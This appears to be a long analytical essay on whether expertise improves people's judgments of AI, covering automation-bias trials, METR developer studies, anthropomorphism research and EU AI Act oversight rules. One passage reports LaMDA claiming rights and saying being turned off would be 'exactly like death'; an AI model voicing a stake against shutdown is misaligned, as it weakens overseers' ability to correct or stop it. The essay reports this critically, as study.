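The best readers may even lose the most. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* describes an analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of 50 professionals who read 180 mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas. The software raised the 44 weaker readers' detection rate for relatively easy cancers by 1.6 percentage points but lowered the six strongest readers' rate for difficult cancers by 14.5 points. The strongest readers had more to lose because weaker readers would have missed many of the difficult cancers anyway. The size of the loss is very uncertain because the estimate is based on only six readers and 15 difficult cancers.

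### Doctors trained to use AI

Doctors who also know about AI might do better. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (running GPT-4o). For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

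The doctors with the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The statistically adjusted difference was 14 points. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. If these averages cover all six cases, as they seem to, and the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the first group must have been right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors.

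Using ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted it. The doctors apparently weren't deterred by its errors, perhaps because they didn't notice them.

The trial shows that wrong advice can mislead doctors despite their medical training and a course on AI. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it improved their detection of errors, made them more skeptical of all advice, or did neither. The trial also didn't compare the doctors with laypeople or less experienced doctors, so it can't show how much their medical knowledge helped.

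*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a newer trial, tested a way to help such doctors. In it, 72 AI-trained doctors diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time everyone received three recommendations with planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a colored traffic light and a rating produced by three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

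A benchmark score is the same for every case, so by itself it could only make doctors generally more or less willing to accept advice, whereas a red light marks a particular recommendation to check. The trial's published summary doesn't separate the effects of the two cues, but if the traffic lights caused most of the improvement in detection, much of that improvement came from the other models rather than from the doctors' own knowledge.

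A researcher who plants an error by changing a diagnosis may leave behind reasoning that doesn't fit the new diagnosis, which gives an expert something to notice. A language model that makes its own mistake usually writes an explanation that fits it. Doctors could therefore find errors harder to catch in real use than in these trials, although current models presumably make fewer of them.

### Experts who ignored good advice

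All these studies worry about doctors who accept too much. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found an example of the opposite error. Participants made an estimate, saw a number that supposedly came from an algorithm or from other people, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved toward the advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

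Someone who first says 40%, sees advice of 60% and settles on 45% has given the advice a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored it, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

Laypeople generally gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. US national security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate. They also gave little weight to advice from people, so they seem to have mostly trusted their own judgment rather than distrusted machines in particular.

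In this experiment, expertise lowered acceptance of advice, and there was no evidence that it improved error detection. The experiment could have provided little such evidence, because it wasn't designed to mix sound advice with planted errors. The advice also predated chatbots and was only a number, so the professionals had no reasoning to examine.

The order of events could explain much of the difference between the national-security professionals and the radiologists. The professionals had committed to a forecast before they saw the advice, whereas the doctors in the X-ray experiment saw the advice first. Gaube and colleagues note that people often discount advice relative to their own judgment, and suggest that doctors might rely on AI less if they received its advice only on request. Doctors might then make the radiologists' error of accepting bad advice less often, but the national-security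 professionals' error of discounting good advice more often.

### Programmers and their own speed

Programmers can run an AI's code and see whether it works, so they get faster feedback than most professionals, but they have still badly misjudged how much AI helps them. These judgments are about usefulness rather than understanding, but people who overestimate how useful a tool is may also overestimate what it can do.

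*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on large software projects, which they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task, and they recorded how long the task took.

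Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had saved them 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they were wrong about whether AI would make the tasks longer or shorter.

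The study also allows a rare comparison between subject experts and technical experts. The researchers asked 54 machine learning specialists to predict the result, and they expected AI to cut the time by 38%. A group of 34 economists predicted 39%. The machine learning specialists were off by 57 percentage points and the developers by 43. Knowing the code seems to have been more useful than knowing about AI, although both groups expected AI to save time and it actually slowed the work.

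The developers kept less than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They may have judged each suggestion quite well and still failed to notice how much time the judging took. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could easily make the work feel faster. The study didn't compare experts with beginners or record whether the rejected suggestions were bad, so it can't show whether expertise helped developers spot bad suggestions or just made them accept fewer. It did find that AI slowed developers more on the tasks they knew best.

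That result applies to the AI tools of early 2025. METR (2026) ran a second experiment from August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both estimates were too imprecise to rule out a slowdown. They probably understate the speedup, because many developers now refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

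If the estimate for the returning developers is about right, a developer who consistently believed that AI cut task time by 20% was badly wrong in the spring of 2025 and nearly right a few months later, only because the tools had improved. They have continued to improve since. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to speed up a program as much as people using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight hours.

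Technical workers may again be overestimating how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 of them between February and April, and the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least ten times the value in two or more answers. The researchers could inspect public work by two of the seven, and judged that both had exaggerated.

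METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans toward the explanation that they knew about the earlier trial and corrected for it, but concedes that they may have corrected too far or do different work. Someone who knows that people tend to overestimate has a reason to lower every estimate, but can't learn from that alone which tasks AI speeds up.

### When the AI is better than the expert

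Most of the experiments above assume that an expert could have found the right answer without the AI, but this is true less and less often. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), both could ask questions and order tests on simulated cases. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

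Suppose one of these physicians has to approve or overrule the system's diagnosis in 100 of the hard cases, and that her errors are unrelated to the system's. The system will be right and she will be wrong in about 53 cases, and the reverse will happen in only about 6. If she approves everything, 83 diagnoses will be right. If she could always tell who was right when they disagreed, 89 would be. If she settled every disagreement with a coin toss, only about 60 would be. Some cases are hard for everyone, so she and the system probably tend to make mistakes on the same ones, which would leave her even fewer mistakes to correct.

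She would do more good than harm by overruling the system only if she were about nine times as likely to overrule it in the 6 cases as in the 53. The radiologists in the mammogram study fell far short of this. The very experienced ones were right about 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong and departed from about 18% of the right suggestions, a ratio of less than three. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but a reader with that much skill would probably make a very good system worse by overruling it whenever she disagreed.

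Subject knowledge can still help people judge AI. Microsoft's study compared doctors' diagnoses with the system's, but didn't ask the doctors to judge the system's answers. Judging a diagnosis can be much easier than reaching one. A generalist who would never have thought of a rare disease may recognize that it fits once someone names it, or see that it can't explain the patient's fever. The physicians in the study were also generalists, and a specialist in the right field might have solved many more of the cases.

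An expert can also decide which answers to check carefully. A physician may reasonably accept a diagnosis she couldn't have made herself if the proposed treatment is harmless, but if it is dangerous, she can first order a test that would come out differently if the diagnosis were wrong.

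## The argument that expertise changes the errors instead of removing them

Experts have a mixed record so far. Radiologists rejected more bad advice than other doctors did, but machine learning specialists misjudged AI's effect on programmers' speed by more than the programmers themselves. Perhaps experts make as many mistakes about machines as everyone else, only different ones. The argument for this view goes as follows:

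1. Laypeople judge a system by surface cues, such as how fluently it writes.
2. Experts judge it by how it works, by failures they know about, or by what their field counts as understanding.
3. The experts' cues are also imperfect guides to what a system can do.
4. So expertise moves people's errors toward denial without reducing them.

The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands. Experts' cues could be imperfect and still be better than laypeople's, just as a bathroom scale is imperfect but better than a guess at someone's weight. For the argument to work, the experts' cues would have to be no more informative than fluency, and they would have to make experts deny understanding too often. Expertise would then be like the imaginary course that turned trusting judges into skeptics, changing their response bias but leaving their sensitivity almost the same.

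### What laypeople and experts look at

In *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, Caviola (2025) gives reasons to expect experts and laypeople to diverge, and others to expect them to converge. These hypotheses are about sentience, the capacity for good or bad experiences, but similar ones apply to understanding.

Laypeople and experts might disagree because laypeople go by what they can observe, such as a voice or a style of conversation, while experts know more about what happens inside the system and look at that. People evolved to recognize minds from faces and movements, not from information processing. Experts also have a reason to distrust outward signs, because a system trained on human writing can imitate the signs of pain without having whatever produces them in people. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the gaming problem.

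Experts' and laypeople's judgments might converge because laypeople learn experts' views at school or defer to experts. Experts also have the same instincts as everyone else, and may fall back on them when theory gives little guidance. The internal features that matter to experts may also tend to produce the behavior that impresses laypeople.

Experiments on AI sentience don't show that surface cues easily convince laypeople. In a study by Allen and Caviola, participants could earn more money in a game by "harming" GPT-4, which the researchers had instructed to act as if it were sentient. If harmed, it described its suffering at length and begged them to stop. Participants rated its capacity to suffer at 9.5 out of 100 before the game and 15.1 after.

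Ladak and Caviola asked people to imagine a video call in the year 2200 with a colleague named Emma, who seems human in every way. They then told participants that Emma was an AI and that experts unanimously agreed she had real feelings. Even so, 70% of participants rated an ant as more sentient than Emma. Describing Emma as a digital copy of a human brain raised her ratings only to the ant's level. People might respond differently to a real Emma.

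The claim about surface cues is better supported when people judge whether an answer is right. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Laypeople also reason from their beliefs about how a model works, and those beliefs are often mistaken. In the 2025 poll, 45% of US adults thought a chatbot looks up its answers in a database.

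Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that researchers can hold folk theories too. These are informal explanations that treat one real feature of a system as an explanation of the whole, such as "just autocomplete" and "proto-mind".

Researchers also write about models in human terms. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured this by hiding the system's name in a sentence and having a small language model estimate which pronoun would fit in its place:

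A = log [P("he" or "she") / P("it")]

A score above 0 means the sentence treats the system more like a person than a thing. Among abstracts of computer science papers that mentioned large language models, the share with at least one such sentence rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. In an older collection of language research, from 2007 to 2022, papers on interpretability had some of the highest rates, even though interpretability researchers study how models work inside.

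These figures show that technical knowledge doesn't stop people from describing machines as they describe people. They don't measure belief, because a researcher who writes that a model "knows" something may only be using shorthand.

Good performance can impress experts as well. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) describes an argument by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues about networks that recognize objects in images. Because these networks are about as accurate as people, many researchers suppose they recognize objects in a similar way, but Bowers and colleagues consider the evidence for this remarkably weak. These researchers reason much as the nurse did when she inferred understanding from a good answer.

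### "It only predicts the next word"

Her brother reasoned from how the chatbot works. Spelled out, his argument is that developers trained it to predict the next token and that prediction accounts for everything it writes, so understanding has nothing left to explain. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, argue that such an argument succeeds only if prediction and understanding are competing explanations and prediction is the better one.

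Explanations at different levels often don't compete. A neurologist can explain why a man reached for a glass by describing signals in his nerves, but this doesn't show he wasn't thirsty. Someone who says a model is "just multiplying matrices" has to explain why a physical description rules out understanding in a machine but not in a person.

Describing the training goal doesn't rule out understanding either. A model could correctly complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" by memorizing the sentence or by learning to draw inferences, and "it predicts the next word" is true in both cases.

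The brother could still say that his explanation is better because it is simpler. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that it is also nearly empty, since it fits any output equally well. It would have fitted if the chatbot had recommended ibuprofen, and he can't use it to predict whether the chatbot will still ask about a diuretic when the question is badly worded. The nurse's hypothesis that the chatbot understands how these drugs interact makes a prediction about that, so it could turn out to be wrong.

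Another version of the argument is that language models can't understand anything because of how they were trained. In 2021, Emily Bender and colleagues argued that a model's text can't reflect any representation of the reader's state of mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that later training rewards a model for responses people prefer, which may well lead it to represent what people believe and want. Their answer shows that the skeptics haven't proved their case, but experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model has such representations.

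The argument from prediction is much stronger against a chatbot's claims to be conscious. A model trained on many human descriptions of pain would probably write convincingly about pain whether or not it felt any. The brother would therefore have good reason to discount a chatbot's claim that it was lonely, but the same argument gives him little reason to discount its advice about kidneys.

Lin gives an example of how much the training goal leaves out. GeneGPT connected an older OpenAI model to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. GeneGPT still predicted tokens, but some of those tokens were database queries, and it received the results as new text. Someone who knew only the training goal could not have foreseen the difference.

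Grzankowski and colleagues are less convincing when they propose a positive view. They suggest that people's readiness to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to chatbots is some evidence that chatbots have them, though they don't extend this to consciousness. But many people think a chatbot is a database, and participants in Chen and colleagues' study said that language models know things while mostly denying that the models have beliefs. Everyday talk of what a chatbot "knows" may therefore provide little support even for modest claims about its mind.

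### Known failures

Experts also judge models by their mistakes. They reason that a system with a general ability should succeed wherever that ability is enough, so a failure is evidence that it lacks the ability. Grzankowski and colleagues consider this reasonable only if the missing ability is the best explanation of the failure.

Language models famously miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive this word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", instead of as separate letters, so the mistake is more a problem of perception than of reasoning.

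Another involves an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon refuses to operate on his son, saying "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models gave this answer even to an altered version in which the mother had died, which led some users to conclude that AI only regurgitates. But people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark often answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes from this that they can't reason. Frequent slips of this kind would still be a good reason to doubt a system, whatever their cause.

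Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of ignoring obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. In one study, people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

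This defense could excuse almost any failure, so it needs limits. Some models solved puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" but did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues attributed the errors to difficulty counting positions in the new alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run code.

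Millière and Rathkopf would settle such cases by asking whether the failure comes from the same parts of the system that produce its successes. Answering this can require experiments on the network's internal workings, since a list of wrong answers doesn't show which parts produced them.

Evidence of models' failures also goes out of date. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) uses "underclaiming" for statements that make the best current systems sound less capable than they are. In 2017, researchers showed that small additions to a reading test could fool models but not people. The best system they tested scored 81 on the original test and 39 on an altered version. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on that version, yet later papers still cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

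Bowman also looked at ten randomly chosen 2021 conference papers that analyzed language models. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model got 96% right. A researcher could therefore have read the latest papers and still had an outdated picture of what models could do. Someone who had only tried a new model might have had a more accurate one, at least for the tasks she tried.

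A test can also be difficult by design. Researchers sometimes collect only questions that a particular model gets wrong, which is useful for finding weaknesses. But that model would score zero on such a test however capable it was, and similar models would also do badly. Bowman therefore recommends that anyone reporting a failure state which model failed, whether better ones exist, and whether the test was designed to trick it.

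### Machines and idealized humans

A field can set a standard for understanding that even people don't meet. Buckner (2021) warns in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* against "anthropofabulation", Buckner's earlier term for judging animals or machines against an exaggerated picture of human ability. For example, critics complain that neural networks need millions of images to learn what children seem to learn from one example.

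Buckner replies that an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles. At ten to twelve images per second, roughly the rate at which people begin to see continuous motion, that is 6,000 to 7,200 images. The infant's brain may also replay the experience many times during sleep. Buckner concludes that the ten minutes could fairly count as tens of thousands of training examples.

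That estimate favors the machines, because most of those images are nearly identical and may teach the infant little. But counting the whole session as one example is clearly wrong. The article is also mainly about image recognition and games, and Buckner deliberately left out language.

In another comparison, neural networks confidently labeled meaningless patterns as familiar objects. Zhou and Firestone found that people could usually guess the network's label when they, like the network, had to choose from a list. The labels had seemed to show that the networks saw nothing the way people do, but people normally have an option the networks lacked, which is to say that a pattern is nothing in particular.

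*Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a response to Buckner's later book on neural networks, disputes this defense, arguing that even ChatGPT-4o struggled with problems that had troubled earlier systems. That may have been true of this 2024 model, but the claim needs checking again on newer ones.

Experts can also dismiss a model's successful method because it isn't the human one, which Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism". A model that has only memorized a table of sums can't really add, because it will fail on new ones. But if a model adds by a method that no person uses, and the method works for new numbers too, its strangeness is no reason to deny that the model can add. A follower of Searle could still deny that the model understands addition, because Searle's standard for understanding is not whether the method works.

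*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* warns that judging machines by human standards can also make them look better than they are, because they may pass exams designed for people through memorization or shortcuts.

The argument is therefore right that experts' cues are imperfect. In most of the examples, experts underrate machines, but Bowman, Buckner, and Millière and Rathkopf were all looking for that kind of error. None of them counted how often researchers overrate machines, so their examples can't show that underrating them is more common.

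### Experts who credit machines with too much

Researchers were already warning each other in the 1970s about overrating machines. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), McDermott criticized programmers for giving parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". He writes that a programmer who does this may "mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself" (reproduced in *wishful mnemonics*, 2023). He suggested calling the same code "G0034" and then trying to convince someone that it performed some part of understanding.

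McDermott called such names wishful mnemonics. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, lists them among four fallacies that lead AI researchers to make overconfident predictions. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, gives the example of a program that extracts information from texts. It is natural to call this "reading" and then to assume that the program does something close to what people do when they read.

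"Reasoning" and "thinking" may be today's wishful mnemonics. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object to using these names for the text a model writes before its answer. The names suggest that the text records human-like steps and shows how the model reached its answer. A less suggestive name might have helped the participants in Levy and colleagues' experiment, who were barely better than chance at telling which sentence had influenced another.

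It is unclear how much such names mislead researchers. Hou and colleagues found that human-like wording made no substantial difference to laypeople's opinions about AI. But their participants spent an average of 38 minutes on the whole task, while a researcher may use the same words every day for years.

The best-known expert to overestimate a machine is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) reports that he had spent most of his seven years at the company working on search, including personalization algorithms and AI, and had helped develop an algorithm to remove bias from machine learning systems. In the fall of 2021, he began testing the chatbot LaMDA for discriminatory or hateful language. It wrote about its rights and said that being turned off would be "exactly like death", and he became convinced that it was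 sentient.

Lemoine knew what kind of program LaMDA was, but he didn't judge it by how it worked. "I know a person when I talk to it," he told Tiku, adding that it didn't matter whether the person had a brain or a billion lines of code. He said he had reached this conclusion as a priest, not a scientist, and had then tried to support it with experiments.

When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said it was telling her what she wanted to hear, because she had never treated it like a person. He may have been right that the chatbot adapted its answers to the user. But that would also explain why it had told him it feared death, and he didn't apply that explanation to his own conversation.

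Lemoine overrated LaMDA's competence too. He called it his best research assistant ever and said it had good ideas for unifying quantum theory with general relativity. When Tiku asked LaMDA for bold ideas on climate change, it suggested public transportation, eating less meat, buying food in bulk and reusable bags.

Lemoine was one engineer, so his case can't show what experts usually believe. *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* (Kahn, 2022) reported that AI researchers agreed he was wrong. A later note in *Google's AI chatbot* (Prater, 2022) reports that many other people have since become convinced that chatbots are conscious, but it doesn't say how many of them are experts.

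Blaise Agüera y Arcas was one of the two Google executives who looked into Lemoine's claims and dismissed them. That same week, he published an article saying he increasingly felt he was talking to "something intelligent". He and Lemoine worked for the same company and had talked with the same system. Both were impressed, but they disagreed about whether it was sentient, so their technical knowledge alone can't explain the difference.

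### Whether expertise reduces errors

Experts aren't consistently more skeptical of AI than other people. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, AI researchers were slightly less inclined than the public to think that current systems have experiences, but more open to the idea that future ones might. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the domain experts underestimated AI's progress less than the superforecasters did. The machine learning specialists in METR's experiment expected too much of AI.

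The claim that expertise doesn't reduce errors is weakest for subject experts, such as the radiologists in the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. If we assume that every error after bad advice came from following it, d′, which measures how well readers told good advice from bad, was 0 for the inexperienced readers and about 0.8 for the very experienced ones. The very experienced readers were also somewhat stricter about accepting advice (c was −0.51, compared with −0.84), but a difference in strictness alone couldn't have produced the difference in d′. These are rough estimates from a small study.

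Feedback is a plausible reason for the experienced readers' advantage. Radiologists sometimes learn from later tests whether a suspicious spot was cancer, and over the years this could teach them which signs to trust. But none of these studies varied how much feedback experts received, so experience might help for other reasons, such as exposure to more unusual cases.

Two trials that Lin describes show that experts can do better with the same AI system when they work with it differently. In a 2024 trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the latter. In a follow-up, doctors and the AI assessed each case independently, and then the AI wrote a synthesis of both assessments. Doctors' accuracy rose to 82–85%, compared with 75% with conventional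 resources.

The synthesis may have helped by showing doctors where the two assessments disagreed, and therefore what to check. It didn't indicate which assessment was right, so the trial doesn't test feedback. The trial also measured the accuracy of the diagnoses, not what the doctors believed about GPT-4. Still, doctors evidently don't need to learn more about language models to benefit more from using one.

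### Professional interest

Experts may also benefit from overrating or underrating machines. Bowman describes "strategic underclaiming", in which researchers who worry about harmful systems emphasize the systems' limits, hoping fewer organizations will use them. He thinks this can backfire. A manager who sees a system work every day has little reason to trust a researcher who says it understands nothing, and may then ignore the same researcher's accurate warning that it is biased.

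Caution can protect a researcher's reputation too. McDermott wrote that AI had always been "on the border of respectability", and that its researchers were defensive about this in public but privately proud of exploring weird ideas. Such researchers might publicly deny things they consider possible.

Other interests favor exaggeration. Bowman thinks hype is probably worst in companies' publicity and in the media, but he also finds it in research. He cites a prominent paper that claimed machine translation had reached human quality when it had not. In the survey by Højer and colleagues, researchers who aimed to create intelligent technology were more likely to call current systems intelligent, although they may have adopted that aim because they already believed this.

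The same company can have an interest in both kinds of error, because it benefits if customers think its product is capable but could face costly demands if they think it can suffer. Caviola notes that developers, policymakers and consumers would all have reasons not to acknowledge AI sentience if doing so were expensive, and that companies might change their definitions to avoid scrutiny. In 2022, Google planned to build LaMDA into products such as Search while telling Lemoine that there was "lots of evidence" that it wasn't sentient. Both positions suited Google, but that doesn't make either false.

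An expert's vested interest in a claim is a reason to examine it more closely, not to reject it. *Deflating Deflationism* has four authors, two of whom work at Google, which benefits if people take its models seriously. But the paper's example about Socrates would be just as good if a critic of Google had thought of it. Vested interests are more of a problem when experts give only an opinion, because readers then have no argument to check.

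### What remains of the argument

Expertise tends to change people's errors without reducing them when experts rely on general facts about a system and rarely find out whether their judgments were right. The argument doesn't hold for experts in general, because they don't always err toward denying that machines understand, and some are better than other people at telling good answers from bad.

Knowing that a model predicts the next token doesn't help experts tell its good answers from its bad ones, because it is true of both. If the current model no longer makes the mistakes that older ones did, knowing about those mistakes is equally unhelpful and can make experts too skeptical. General facts can also make experts too generous, for example if they know that models keep improving and assume that a new one can already do a particular task.

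The nurse's knowledge of drug interactions is different because it gives her reason to doubt some answers and not others. Her brother could have this kind of knowledge too, if he had tested how the chatbot responds to reworded medical questions. Information helps when it distinguishes one case from another, and either kind of expert may have or lack it.

Experts can get feedback on some attributions but not on others. An engineer who predicts a model will fail at a task can run it and find out. If he says the model has no experiences, or that it understands nothing in Searle's sense, no test result will show whether he was right. More years in the field may make him more confident about such questions without making him more accurate.

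Researchers could test the argument directly by asking AI specialists and laypeople to predict how a current model will do on the same tasks. If expertise only moves errors toward denial, the two groups should have the same d′, and the specialists should have a higher c. If expertise improves judgment, the specialists should have a higher d′. The prediction experiments described earlier didn't include AI specialists as a separate group, so this comparison still needs to be made.

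## What this means for human oversight

Organizations often ask a person to check an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. This overseer has to notice an error, judge how serious it is and step in. An overseer who credits the system with too much or too little understanding can fail at any of these steps.

Suppose a bank's AI system recommends whether to approve loan applications and gives a brief reason, and a loan officer makes the final decision. The system recommends rejecting a ski instructor because of "irregular income". He earns almost nothing from May to November, but he has lived this way for twelve years and never missed a payment.

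A trusting officer assumes the system understood that ski lessons are seasonal and took this into account, so she doesn't open the applicant's bank statements. A skeptical officer thinks the system just matches patterns, so he is more likely to look. But he also dismisses its warning about the next applicant, who has hidden a second loan.

Even if both officers notice the problem, they may misjudge how much it matters. The trusting officer treats it as a one-off slip. But a system that misreads one seasonal income will probably misread others, so she should also check whether it wrongly rejected fruit pickers and fishermen. The skeptical officer concludes that the system can't assess income at all and starts ignoring its sound recommendations about people with regular salaries.

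An officer who trusts the system may keep quiet about her doubts because she assumes it found something in the data that she missed. A skeptical officer readily overrules it, even when his own guess is worse.

An overseer can fail to notice an error, decide it isn't worth acting on, or decide to act but not overrule it. Suppose a bank's system makes 200 recommendations and 20 are wrong. An officer notices 12 of the 20, thinks 10 of those are worth acting on, and overrules 7. If she also overrules 9 of the 180 right recommendations (only 5%), the bank ends up with 22 wrong decisions instead of 20. Her review could still be worthwhile, but only if the 7 mistakes she corrected were more serious in total than the 9 she made.

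### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's oversight rules but left their main wording unchanged. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

According to the current text on the European Commission's page *Article 14*, providers, the companies that develop these systems, must enable overseers to understand a system's "relevant capacities and limitations", monitor it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions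 for police and border control.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines the legal implications of mentioning this bias explicitly. The article has no similar warning about rejecting good output, so a bank could follow it closely and still train officers to be suspicious without checking how many sound recommendations they reject.

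The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organizations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It doesn't specify how an organization should establish that someone is competent. According to an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams in practice point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough.

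Some deployers have further duties, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended text. Before a bank first uses a credit-scoring system, it must assess the risks to people's rights and describe its human oversight to the authorities, but it doesn't have to show that the oversight catches mistakes. If the bank later has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the authorities and the provider or distributor, and suspend use. An officer who dismissed the ski instructor's rejection as a one-off mistake would not start that process.

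Article 4, on AI literacy, used to require organizations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. Lawmakers reasoned that the stricter duty didn't suit every organization and was a burden, particularly for smaller companies. The European Commission had advised that even the old duty didn't require organizations to measure employees' knowledge of AI.

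The literacy duty has applied since February 2025, but the oversight rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Systems already in use by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly afterward, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank could therefore keep using an old system without following these rules, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

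The weaker literacy rule may matter less than it seems, because in the logic-problem studies, people who claimed to understand AI better were no better at judging their own results. It seems more serious that nobody has to measure whether overseers detect errors.

### Green's objection

Policymakers in the United States have also embraced human oversight. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes keeping a "human in the loop" as quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in government.

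Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, but an agency can get around this by having someone approve the output without scrutiny. Others require human discretion or "meaningful" oversight, which helps only if people overrule algorithms at the right times.

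Green cites many studies in which people oversaw algorithms poorly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct three times as often as they were. US judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations sometimes increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, and automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Overseers may also lack time. In a 2025 comment to the *Financial Times*, reproduced in the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025), Green says they have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

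Green's second complaint is that oversight rules make bad algorithms look safe. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use the score if it doesn't change any sentences, and that if it does change them, the judges' discretion hasn't removed the worry about its errors.

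Green would instead require a government agency to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and win public approval before starting. If nobody trusts the algorithm without a human reviewer, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

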